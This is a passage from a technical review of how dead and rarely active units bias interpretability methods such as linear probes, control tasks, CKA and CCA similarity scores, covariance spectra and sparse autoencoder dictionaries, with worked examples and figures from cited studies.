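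Dead units would add a second bias. If 70% of a layer's units are dead, as in some early layers of OPT-66B, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 300 live ones. In a later layer with no dead units, all 1,000 are live. Probe accuracy could then rise with depth only because the probe has more live inputs. Sampling only from live units removes this second bias but not the first.

Alain and Bengio's results for another classifier, ResNet-50, suggest that the number of inputs is not always the main influence on a probe's error. They averaged each channel over the image, which gave the probes 256 inputs in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. The error fell from 94% to 31% over the network, including a drop from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels. It rose from 76% to 77% where the number of channels doubled from 512 to 1,024. Most of the improvement must therefore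 have come from something other than width, though neither experiment counted dead units.

Control tasks are a common check on whether a probe has merely memorised its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each distinct word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, but were more selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

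Selectivity is harder to interpret when layers differ in their number of live units. A linear probe with L live inputs and an intercept can fit any labels for L + 1 examples in general position. That is 4,097 examples for a layer with 4,096 live units, but about 1,230 for a layer of the same width with 70% of its units dead. A probe on the second layer can memorise fewer random labels, so its control accuracy should be lower and its selectivity higher, even if both probes do equally well on the real task.

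Rarely active units should have the opposite effect. A unit that fires for only one word lets a probe learn that word's random label. The narrow word detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT-66B could therefore raise control accuracy in the layers that contain them. In both cases, the units would change selectivity without changing how well the layer represents grammar.

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, as an experiment in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows. The experiment tested Hewitt and Liang's argument that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the labels are random. If they were right, the choice of layer or model should make little difference to control accuracy. But when a part-of-speech control task was repeated on a randomly initialised model, accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. The experiment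 doesn't show that dead or rare units caused the drop, since random initialisation changes much else.

### Probes limited to a few units

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons, to find out whether language models store a feature in one neuron or spread it over many. They read the feedforward neurons of the Pythia models after the activation function, which is GELU. Several of their rules for choosing the k neurons score each neuron separately, for example by the difference between its class means or by how much information its output gives about the label. A dead unit scores zero under both of these rules, so neither selects it as long as at least k informative units exist.

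Dead units can more easily distort the comparison with random units. If 70% of a layer's units are dead, a probe on one random unit has a 70% chance of receiving no information. With eight random units, an average of 2.4 are live, and the chance that all eight are dead is 6%. Dead units would therefore lower the random baseline most when k is small, and make the feature look more concentrated in special units than it is.

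Gurnee and colleagues found that probes performed much better on selected neurons than on random ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. A probe on one random neuron scored 0.573 on average, compared with 0.832 for a probe on the neuron with the largest difference in class means. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.755 and 0.890.

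Dead units probably don't explain the gap. In all its experiments, the paper kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer. If the random neurons also came from this filtered set, few or none were dead. Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 feedforward neurons, so dead ones could have passed the filter only if they made up more than half of the layer. The paper also used random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer as a baseline, which is safer because every mixture includes the live neurons.

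The filter can also remove informative neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron outputs 10 on one example in 1,000, all of them in one of two equally large classes, its mean output differs between the classes by just 0.02. It may therefore miss the top 1,024 even if it identifies a rare case perfectly. One of the paper's methods can find the best possible set of k neurons, but it searched only the top 50 and often reached its one-minute time limit. Its guarantee doesn't cover neurons that the filter had already removed.

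Counting dead units in a layer's width also makes a result sound sparser. Ten units are 0.24% of a layer with 4,096 units, but if only 1,229 units are live, the ten are 0.81% of the units that could have carried the feature.

### A probe study that counted its dead units

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt asked what a successful probe shows about a network. A probe can succeed because the probed property accounts for most of the variation in the activations, which they call a linear world model, or because the layer is so rich that almost any property can be read from it linearly.

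To tell the two apart, they proposed three further measurements. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that can be explained by the property, whereas a probe predicts the property from the activations. Spectral concentration measures the extent to which the layer's most variable directions are linear functions of the property. The third measurement tests a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, under another.

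They first tried these on a simulation with a known answer. Each input came from two random numbers, which 256 fixed cosine functions turned into a more complicated signal. A ReLU network then computed up to 1,024 features from that signal, and a ridge probe tried to recover the two numbers. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) at the full width.

| Network | Ordinary probe | Reverse predictivity |
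|---|---|---|
| Random weights, untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with strong weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The ordinary probe was perfect every time, even on a network that had learned nothing. In DINOv3, an image model, a probe also recovered the positions of people and animals in simple drawings well, with an R² of 0.88. Reverse predictivity was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much of a layer's activity concerns the property. Reverse predictivity has weaknesses too. On one set of simple shapes, an untrained copy of DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the trained model 0.09, probably because basic properties like size account for much of the variation in such images even before any processing.

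Kutluozen and colleagues audited the hidden ReLU units of the simulated network trained with strong weight decay to confirm that the network was truly nonlinear. Over five runs, with 2,000 new inputs each, an average of 3.59% of the 1,024 units, or about 37, were dead. Another 93.67% fired on between 5% and 95% of inputs. The remaining 28 or so were rarely on or rarely off, so only a few units could have caused the problems of the three-example case. The average unit fired on 27% of inputs. The evidence for nonlinearity is convincing, because the inputs produced nearly 2,000 different patterns of active units, where a network that behaved linearly would produce one.

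The audit is less informative about the probe. The probe's inputs were 1,024 features that each mix all the ReLU units, so a dead unit did not appear as a column of zeros. With 37 dead units, the features lose at most 37 of their 1,024 independent directions. This loss could hardly matter, because the probe had only two numbers to recover and two directions held 99.6% of the variance. The paper gives no dead-unit count for the untrained network or the image models.

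With a fixed ridge penalty of 1, the paper's probe on the untrained copy of DINOv3 had an R² of 0.33. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out parts of the training data, the untrained model's R² doubled to 0.66, while the trained model's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same penalty suppressed them much more. For example, under a penalty of 1, a direction keeps 91% of its fitted weight if its squared values sum to 10, but only 33% if they sum to 0.5. The untrained features were weak, not dead, but a researcher who used only the fixed penalty would have greatly overstated how much training had added.

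None of these studies varies the share of dead units and measures what happens to a probe. The dependence on the penalty, the unreliable rankings and the drop in control accuracy are measured results, but in each case something other than dead units changed. The effects of leftover weights, standardisation, shrinkage and sampling by nominal width are derived. Their direction is certain under the stated assumptions, but their size in a real language model is unknown.

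## Which covariance and similarity measures do dead units change?

Dead units don't affect some linear probes but break others, notably those that invert a covariance matrix. Similarly, they change only some of the statistics that describe a layer or compare two layers. A dead unit outputs zero for every example, so it adds nothing to the dot product of any two examples or to the distance between them, and measures built from those dot products or distances don't change. Measures that divide by a unit's variance, take the logarithm of a variance, or count units do change.

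In the table, X and Y are the centred activations of two layers, d is the number of units in a layer, and Σ is the layer's covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_d are the variances along the layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. The fraction p_i is component i's share of the total variance. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A nearly dead unit has a tiny but nonzero variance.

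| Measure | Formula | Effect of dead units | Effect of nearly dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Σv = λv | Non-zero ones unchanged | Each adds one tiny λ |
| Participation ratio (PR), an effective rank | (sum of λ_i)² ÷ sum of λ_i² | None | Almost none |
| Spectral entropy, the evenness of the variances | −(sum of p_i log p_i) | None | Almost none |
| Linear CKA, the similarity of two layers | ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) | None | Almost none |
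| Correlation of two units | covariance ÷ product of standard deviations | Undefined | Count as much as any unit |
| Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance | X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) | No inverse exists | Amplified |
| Log-determinant, the log of the volume the activations fill | sum of log λ_i | Minus infinity | Much lower |
| Mean canonical correlation (CCA), another similarity | (ρ_1 + … + ρ_d) ÷ d | No inverse, or a lower score | Count as much as any unit |
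| Participation ratio per unit | PR ÷ d | Lower | Lower |

These results all follow from algebra. For example, if the variance is spread evenly over m directions, the participation ratio is m, and adding any number of zero eigenvalues doesn't change it.

### Unchanged scores and chance levels

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing two layers' responses to the same examples. The score is high when pairs of examples that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Neuroscientists use a related method, representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between examples. With an extra centring step, this method is equivalent to CKA, according to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025). Dead units therefore change neither CKA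 nor the centred version of representational similarity analysis.

The number of live units still affects how to read a CKA score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated layers get a positive score by chance, and that this chance score grows as the layers get wider relative to the number of examples, n. If a layer's L live units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the paper's calculation leads to a chance score of about L/(n + L). For two layers of 4,096 live units and 10,000 examples, that is 0.29. If 70% of the units in each layer are dead, it is 0.11. Deleting the dead columns wouldn't change either score, but a researcher comparing the two pairs of layers might mistake the gap between them for a real difference in similarity.

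Gröger and colleagues correct similarity scores by shuffling the examples in one layer many times, recomputing the score each time, and treating a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. Shuffling leaves a dead unit's column of zeros unchanged, so the method accounts for dead units without having to count them. A correction based on the layer's nominal width would subtract too much. When they applied the shuffling method to evidence that large models converge on the same representation, most of the apparent convergence on CKA and similar measures disappeared, but agreement about which examples are nearest neighbours remained.

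### Averaging correlations that don't exist

Suppose a layer has ten units, three of them live, and each pair of live units has a correlation of 0.6. The layer has 45 pairs of units, and 42 of those include a dead unit, so their correlations are undefined. If the researcher sets them to zero, the average is

(3 × 0.6 + 42 × 0) ÷ 45 = 0.04

If the researcher leaves out the undefined correlations, the average is 0.6. If the researcher sets them to zero, it is 0.04. Both averages are valid, but they describe different things, so a paper that reports "mean correlation" without stating how it handled undefined values is ambiguous by a factor of 15 here. In general, for a layer with L live units out of d, setting undefined values to zero multiplies the live average by L(L − 1) ÷ [d(d − 1)], which in a wide layer is roughly the square of the live share. With 70% of units dead, the average falls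 to about 9% of its value among live units. A mean correlation that falls during training could therefore mean that the units became less related, or only that more of them died.

A dead unit's correlation with itself is also undefined, so the analyst has to choose its diagonal entry in the correlation matrix too. The three live units in the example give eigenvalues of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and a participation ratio of 1.74. Putting zeros on the diagonal for the dead units leaves the ratio at 1.74. Putting ones there, as for any ordinary unit, adds seven eigenvalues of 1 and raises the ratio to 8.2, so a layer with three live units appears to use more than eight dimensions. Dead units don't affect the participation ratio of a covariance matrix, but they can affect that of a correlation matrix.

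### Why whitening and CCA amplify nearly dead units

Whitening divides the activations along each principal component by that component's standard deviation. It therefore multiplies a component with a variance of one millionth by 1,000, whether that component carries a faint signal or rounding noise. The log-determinant is also very sensitive to these components. Each adds ln(0.000001), or about −13.8, so 100 of them lower the total by about 1,380. A component with a variance of 1 adds nothing.

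Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has whitening built in. It finds a weighted sum of units in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search among the directions that remain. The results are the canonical correlations ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on. To compare CCA with CKA, let a_i be the values of component i in the first layer over all examples, rescaled to length 1. Let b_j be the same for component j in the second layer, with variance κ_j. Then

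mean squared CCA = sum of (a_i · b_j)² ÷ d

CKA = sum of λ_i κ_j (a_i · b_j)² ÷ √(sum of λ_i² × sum of κ_j²)

where the sums with both i and j run over all pairs. The main difference is the weights λ_i κ_j. CKA gives a match between two low-variance components almost no weight, and CCA gives it as much as a match between the largest two.

Suppose two layers of 100 units share 50 signals exactly, each with a variance of 1. The next table shows how the other 50 units affect the two scores when the sample is large.

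| The other 50 units in each layer | CKA | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 1 | 1 |
| Dead, dividing by the number of directions that vary | 1 | 1 |
| Dead, dividing by all 100 units | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nearly dead, with unrelated outputs | about 1 | about 0.5 |

The disagreement in the last row partly reflects different purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether two layers carry the same information at any strength may prefer CCA, but CCA can't distinguish a faint signal from noise. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that if the activations in each of two layers span as many dimensions as there are examples, any measure that invertible linear transformations leave unchanged, including CCA, gives both layers the same score against a third. Dead units don't add dimensions to that span, so a layer with more units than examples can still avoid this problem.

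Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, reduce the noise by discarding low-variance components before running CCA. They keep enough components to explain 99% of the variation, which they say helps remove neurons that are "constant zero, or noise with small magnitude". This works for dead units, but the rule in their appendix is less effective for nearly dead ones because it adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, instead of variances. If a layer has 10 components with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule keeps 99 components, while a rule based on variance would keep 10.

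A tutorial in Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), reproduced in notebook.community's *Introduction*, shows how much such choices matter. It uses 10,000 images to compare the second hidden layers of two networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each layer has 500 units, and the baseline is the score for same-sized tables of random numbers.

| Method | Two networks | Random baseline |
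|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA over all directions | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| CCA after keeping 20 components | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| CCA weighted by each direction's contribution to the layer | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The activations are the same in all three rows. The 480 discarded components may come from dead units, nearly dead units or weak combinations of live ones, and the tutorial doesn't distinguish between these. It warns that low-variance directions may carry meaningful signal in some networks, such as those with saturating activation functions.

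### Dead units in graphs of each class

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's study of neural collapse has the best measurements of how large the problem of undefined correlations is. They trained their six-layer classifiers with ten random seeds on each of four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each class, they turned a layer into a graph with its 4,096 units as nodes. The weight of the edge between two units is the absolute value of their correlation over that class's training images, or zero if the correlation is undefined.

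To compare two classes, they reduced each graph to its maximum spanning tree, the 4,095 edges that connect all the units with the greatest total weight. They sorted each tree's weights and took the mean squared difference between the two lists.

Dead units alone can change this distance. Suppose a layer has ten units, of which three are live for sandals and five for coats, and every live pair has a correlation of 0.6 in both classes. Each tree has nine edges. The sandal tree has seven zeros and two weights of 0.6, and the coat tree has five zeros and four weights of 0.6. The sorted lists differ in two places, only because the classes have different numbers of dead units, and the distance is 2 × 0.36 ÷ 9 = 0.08.

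The trained networks had large numbers of such units in their last hidden layer. The table gives averages over the ten seeds.

| Dataset | Dead for an average class: at the start | Partway through | At the end | Dead for some classes but not all, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 781 (19%) | 570 (14%) | 1,058 (26%) | 2,446 (60%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 857 (21%) | 412 (10%) | 1,207 (29%) | 3,230 (79%) |
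| CIFAR-10 | 569 (14%) | 124 (3%) | 998 (24%) | 2,082 (51%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 819 (20%) | 227 (6%) | 2,278 (56%) | 4,095 (all but one) |

The paper's abstract gives 24–56% as the share of units that are dead for some classes and active for others, but that range is the share dead for an average class. The main text gives the class-selective share as 51–79%, excluding CIFAR-100.

At the start of training, the difference between two classes' dead-unit counts had a rank correlation of 0.12 to 0.65 with the distance between the classes' graphs. By the end, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.99, so the dead-unit counts alone could predict almost the whole ordering of the distances.

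Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto then repeated the analysis with only the units that were dead for fewer than 20% of classes.

| Dataset | Units kept | Distance with all units, start to end | Distance with kept units, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,577 | 0.0056 to 0.0090 | 0.0066 to 0.0074 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,232 | 0.0051 to 0.0618 | 0.0064 to 0.0375 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,624 | 0.0031 to 0.0074 | 0.0036 to 0.0033 |
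| CIFAR-100 | 161 | 0.0043 to 0.0225 | 0.0027 to 0.0301 |

After correction, the distance still shows a clear overall increase on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it first falls 11-fold and 15-fold, respectively, then climbs back to about where it began. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto conclude that something besides dead units drives the late rise. Their correction is too lenient to establish that for the tree distance, because a unit that is dead for one of the ten classes can stay in the analysis. On at least two datasets, the gap in dead-unit counts still correlated with the corrected distance at 0.95 or more.

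The correlations left out of the tree give better support. Their distances between classes were less strongly linked to the gap in dead counts (0.11 to 0.71). After the correction, these distances still ended higher than they began on every dataset, though only slightly on MNIST.

The paper's other main result is that differences within a class grow during training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class's images into random halves, built a graph from each half and measured the distance between the two graphs. By the end of training, this distance had grown 81-fold on MNIST, 242-fold on Fashion-MNIST and 61-fold on CIFAR-10. The correction reduced this only to 63-fold, 217-fold and 47-fold, so units that are dead for many classes explain little of the growth. Units that are nearly dead within a class might explain it. If a unit fires on three images of a class, there is a one in four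 chance that all three land in the same half, which leaves the unit dead in the other half. The corrected set can include many such units, because firing on three images is enough to count as live. Nobody has tested this explanation, but repeating the analysis with a minimum number of firings per class would test it.

The CIFAR-100 results are unreliable after the correction because it leaves only 161 units, 4% of the layer. The correction also selects unusual units, since most of the layer was dead for at least 20 of the 100 classes. Each class has only 500 images, so two unrelated units correlate at around ±0.06 by chance in a half of 250. The measurement also seems noisy, because before training, two halves of one class differed 0.57 times as much as two different classes, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 times on the other datasets.

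### Dead directions without dead units

A covariance matrix can be singular even when every unit is live, for example when two units always give the same output. A scan for dead units won't detect this, but whitening and the log-determinant fail just as they do with a dead unit.

Layer normalisation creates a direction like this by design. It subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and rescales them, which gives values x̂_1 to x̂_d that sum to zero. It then multiplies each value by a learned gain g_i and adds a learned bias b_i, so the output is y_i = g_i x̂_i + b_i. Dividing by the gains and adding up gives

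y_1/g_1 + … + y_d/g_d = b_1/g_1 + … + b_d/g_d

The right-hand side is the same for every input, so the activations never vary along the direction (1/g_1, …, 1/g_d). *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) checked this in DINOv2, an image model. The standard deviation along this direction was 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, and in every block the direction matched the one with the least variance. No feedforward unit in the model had incoming and outgoing weights that were both close to zero. Models that normalise without subtracting the mean, such as Llama, don't have this constraint.

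The companion theory paper, Shirodkar (2026), *Dead Directions*, uses "dead direction" slightly differently, for a direction in the space of a network's weights along which the Fisher information falls to zero. Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a change in the weights. The paper distinguishes dead directions from "sloppy" ones, where the response is weak but not zero. The two uses of "dead direction" are connected through the next layer's weights. If a combination of activations is always zero, adding its coefficients to the weights of a unit in the next layer changes nothing. If the combination is always some other constant, the unit's input sum shifts by the same amount on every input.

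The method takes its candidate directions from those in which a layer's inputs or gradients vary least. It then moves the weights a distance t along a candidate and records how fast the Fisher information grows. For a unit that has lost its incoming and outgoing weights, the theory predicts growth proportional to t^(2(k−1)), where k is 2 for GELU and 3 for squared ReLU. Because the activation function fixes k in advance, a match is evidence that the method has found the right kind of direction.

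In a small vision transformer trained from scratch, the measured k matched the prediction in all four settings, but the dead directions often did not lie along single units. The table's alignment score is near 1 when a dead direction lies along one unit and near 0 when it is spread over many.

| | Squared ReLU, weight decay 0.1 | Squared ReLU, weight decay 0.2 | GELU, weight decay 0.1 | GELU, weight decay 0.2 |
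|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with single units | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Number of dead directions | 4 | 2 | 14 | 100 |
| Measured k | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Predicted k | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Counting silent units would miss much of this, most clearly for squared ReLU with the lower weight decay. In another small transformer with GELU units, scanning along single units gave k = 1.29, while scanning along the correct direction gave k = 2.00.

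The training algorithm also affects the alignment. A modified version of Muon left dead directions almost perfectly aligned with units in a squared-ReLU transformer but rotated them in a GELU one. Standard Muon produced no direction clean enough to measure in either transformer. The method needs a fully formed dead direction, so failing to find one doesn't show that all of a layer's directions are in use. The networks trained for these tests were small, and it is unclear how common rotated dead directions are in large language models.

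A simpler check is to compute all the eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix, not just each unit's variance. This needs more examples than units, because n examples can produce at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. With the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class and 4,096 units, at least 3,597 eigenvalues would be zero even if every unit were live.

### What feedforward spectra are taken to show

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) use covariance measures to study what the activation function does inside feedforward blocks. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models and compared the eigenvalues of each block's covariance matrix before and after the function. In standard GPT-2 models with GELU or ReLU, spectral entropy and the participation ratio were higher after the function. They conclude that the function spreads variance more evenly and "reawakens" inactive directions.

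An inactive direction here is a combination of input sums with little variance, so the phrase does not mean that dead units start firing again. Suppose two ReLU units have input sums z and −z, where z is standard normal. The sums always add to zero, so only one direction varies and the participation ratio is 1. After ReLU, the outputs add to |z|, which varies, and the ratio rises to 1.64. Neither unit was dead to begin with, since each fires on half the inputs.

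Real dead units complicate this comparison, because a dead ReLU unit's input sum still varies even though its output doesn't. The unit therefore counts before the activation function and disappears after it, which can push the ratio either way:

- If 100 units have independent input sums with a variance of 1 and 70 of them are dead, the participation ratio falls from 100 to 30.
- If 20 live units have independent input sums with a variance of 1, and one dead unit has a variance of 100, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 20.

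In the second case, only one noisy unit stayed silent, but the result looks like a large reactivation of dead units. Counting the dead units would distinguish the cases.

Jha and Reagen also measure early enrichment, the extent to which the largest components hold most of the variance. It is 0 when all d components have equal variance and close to 1 when a single component holds everything. Dead units raise it. If the live units alone have an enrichment of E, the whole layer has

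1 − (L/d)(1 − E)

If E = 0.4 and half the units are dead, the layer's score is 0.7. If the live units have equal variance and are uncorrelated, E is 0 and the score equals the fraction of units that are dead.

The study presents these measures as predictors of how well a model performs. Within a training run of the GELU model, the participation ratio before the activation function had a correlation with validation loss of −0.97 or stronger at each of eight widths. This is weak evidence of a direct link, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. Comparisons between finished models are more informative, but they use only eight models at a time, and a wider model can have both more active directions and a lower loss because it is larger. The text reports correlations of at least 0.85 in magnitude, with ReLU-type models without layer normalisation as the one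 exception, but the table also shows −0.57 for the entropy after the activation function in one kind of gated model. Jha and Reagen acknowledge that the measures do not directly predict performance on downstream tasks.

Dividing the participation ratio by width makes it even harder to interpret. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with feedforward blocks one to eight times as wide as the residual stream. The participation ratio grew roughly as the width to the power 0.4 to 0.6, with a lot of scatter. Another effective rank, the exponential of the spectral entropy, grew almost in proportion to width. Because the participation ratio per unit falls as width grows, they conclude that wide blocks underuse much of their space.

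A low value of that ratio can result from dead units or from overlap between live units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and a participation ratio of 100, or 0.1 per unit. Adding 1,000 dead units lowers the per-unit value to 0.05, and so does adding an exact copy of every existing unit. The models in this study use SiLU gates and so probably have few dead units, which makes overlap the more likely explanation. In a ReLU model, the same value could come from either cause.

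## What do dead latents do to sparse autoencoder results?

Dead latents affect results that depend on the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or on latents drawn from it at random. The effect can be large, because in some autoencoders more than 95% of the latents are dead. Deleting dead latents does not change the reconstruction error or the average number of latents that fire.

### Two ways for a latent to die

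An autoencoder turns an activation vector x into n latents, held in z, and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z_pre = W_enc(x − b) + b_enc

z = σ(z_pre)

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

All the latents share the vector b, which the encoder subtracts from the input and the decoder adds back. Each latent also has its own bias in b_enc. The function σ makes z sparse. In a ReLU autoencoder, σ is ReLU, and a penalty on activity keeps most latents at zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced the TopK autoencoder, which applies ReLU, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

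In both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, a latent is dead if its input sum is negative on every example. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent with a positive input sum can also be dead if it never ranks among the top k. Suppose k is 1 and three latents have input sums that stay within 1 of 10, 4 and −6, respectively. The first fires on every input, and the other two never fire, even though the second always has a positive sum.

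Simon and colleagues calculated how many latents are dead before training, when both biases are zero. The share whose sums are always negative is Φ(−C/γ), as for any ReLU unit with random weights. For the ranking, suppose the offset γ is large. The constant parts of the input sums, w·μ, then differ between latents about γ times as much as one latent's sum varies between inputs. Nearly the same k latents win every time, so the others face an almost fixed bar of

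t_k × ‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Over N inputs, the varying part of a latent's sum reaches about C × S/√d, where S is the square root of the total variance. A latent never fires if its constant part lies further than that below the bar, which gives

P(dead) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The table uses 100,000 inputs, and its last column includes the latents whose sums are always negative.

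| Offset γ | Input sum always negative | Never fires in a TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The limit in the last row is 1 − k/n, where the same 64 latents fire on every input and the other 8,128 never do. The formula is approximate because it treats the bar as fixed, but on artificial data it closely matched the measured shares once the offset exceeded about 3.

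Making the dictionary larger does little to help. At an offset of 5 and with k fixed, the formula leaves about 480 of 8,192 latents alive and about 950 of 131,072, so a dictionary 16 times larger has only about twice as many live latents.

### The same settings on different models

Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on a middle layer of each of several language, image, protein and genome models, using the same dictionary size, k and range of learning rates. After training, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3. An appendix gives 98% for AlphaFold3 after training, so the share isn't fixed for that model. The share also varied within models, and in ESM3 it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

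Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the offset predicted death by ranking before training (rank correlation 0.89) slightly better than it predicted permanently negative sums (0.82). In artificial data, the dead share followed the same curve whether the offset was raised by lengthening the mean or by shrinking the variance. This is good evidence that the offset causes death at the start of training.

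The share of latents that are dead before training is weaker evidence about finished autoencoders, because many latents recover during training. In the last GPT-2 layer the researchers tested, 33% of latents were dead before training, yet they could train autoencoders with no dead latents on the middle layer of every language model in the comparison.

### Why some latents recover and others don't

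A dead latent, like any dead ReLU unit, can recover only if something outside it changes. The autoencoder's inputs come from a frozen model, so only the shared bias b and the other latents can change.

Simon and colleagues tracked how dead latents recovered on artificial data with an offset of 20. Latents that had ranked too low to be selected revived within about 200,000 steps, because the selected latents' outputs shrank and lowered the threshold for selection. Latents whose sums were always negative revived only as b moved towards the mean activation, which shrank the constant part w·(μ − b). Some of these were still dead after 2 million steps, and none revived when b was frozen.

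The bias learns slowly because the winning latents learn to reproduce the mean first, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move the bias. The latents learn faster because an encoder weight's gradient includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the length of the mean, while the bias's gradient does not. When only the bias was trained, it covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in ordinary training it covered about 87% in a million steps.

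At offsets of 5 or less, the bias moved almost all the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. At offsets of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

Recovery also depends on the absolute length of the mean, which γ doesn't capture. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have an offset of about 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead in each, but AlphaFold3's mean vector is about 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, the dead share had fallen to 83% for ESM3 but was still 98% for AlphaFold3.

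### What AuxK repairs

The usual remedy is AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. AuxK applies ReLU to the dead latents first, so a latent with a negative sum still gets no gradient from this loss. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, AuxK also didn't make the bias learn faster.

AuxK also prevents some latents from dying because their input sums fall below zero, which happens as the winners' outputs shrink and other latents enter the top k. At an offset of 20, about one latent died this way for every two that avoided dying from ranking below the top k. At 30, the two numbers were about equal, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed. AuxK prevented almost all of these new deaths up to an offset of about 20, but very few at 30.

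AuxK's success therefore varies from model to model. In a middle layer of ESM3 with an offset of about 8, it cut the dead share from about 75% to 25%. In the worst cases, it left at least 75% dead. By contrast, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies autoencoders to medical search, reports that AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in a dictionary of 9,216 latents trained on Gemini text embeddings with k = 64. The average comes from three runs and has a 95% margin of error of 116, which is far smaller than the improvement.

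Two older methods for reviving dead latents are now mostly of historical interest. Resampling periodically gives dead latents new weights, aimed at examples the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients send dead latents an artificial training signal, which shrinks exponentially as the input sum becomes more negative. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why the method failed against large offsets.

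### Centring the activations

A more direct remedy is to start b at the centre of the activations, so the constant part of every input sum is close to zero before training begins. This cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

The ordinary mean can be a poor choice of centre. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pulled the mean away from the typical token. Subtracting the mean increased the share of dead latents in three of them, including from 55% to 89% in one layer of the language model ModernBERT. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to extreme tokens. Subtracting it instead left at most 2.3% of latents dead in all four models.

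Centring also made the ESM3 dictionaries more useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had at least one latent that identified them with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centring the dictionary with 2,048 latents added 39 concepts, while quadrupling its size to 8,192 without centring added 12. The test covers one layer of one model, with k = 16, and only concepts that had already shown up moderately well in a related model. On artificial data, where the true directions are known, centring raised the average best cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.38 to 0.97.

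The paper's claim that the surviving latents are individually more interpretable is less secure. On a measure of how alike a latent's strongest inputs are, centring doubled the number of ESM3 latents that scored above 0.5. But the number with any score more than tripled, from about 1,400 to about 5,000, so the share of them scoring above 0.5 fell. The dictionary contains more high-scoring latents, but the average live latent may be no more interpretable than before.

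A low share of dead latents doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. Rescaling each ESM3 activation vector to a standard size, without centring, reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary found fewer concepts than the one trained on untreated activations.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

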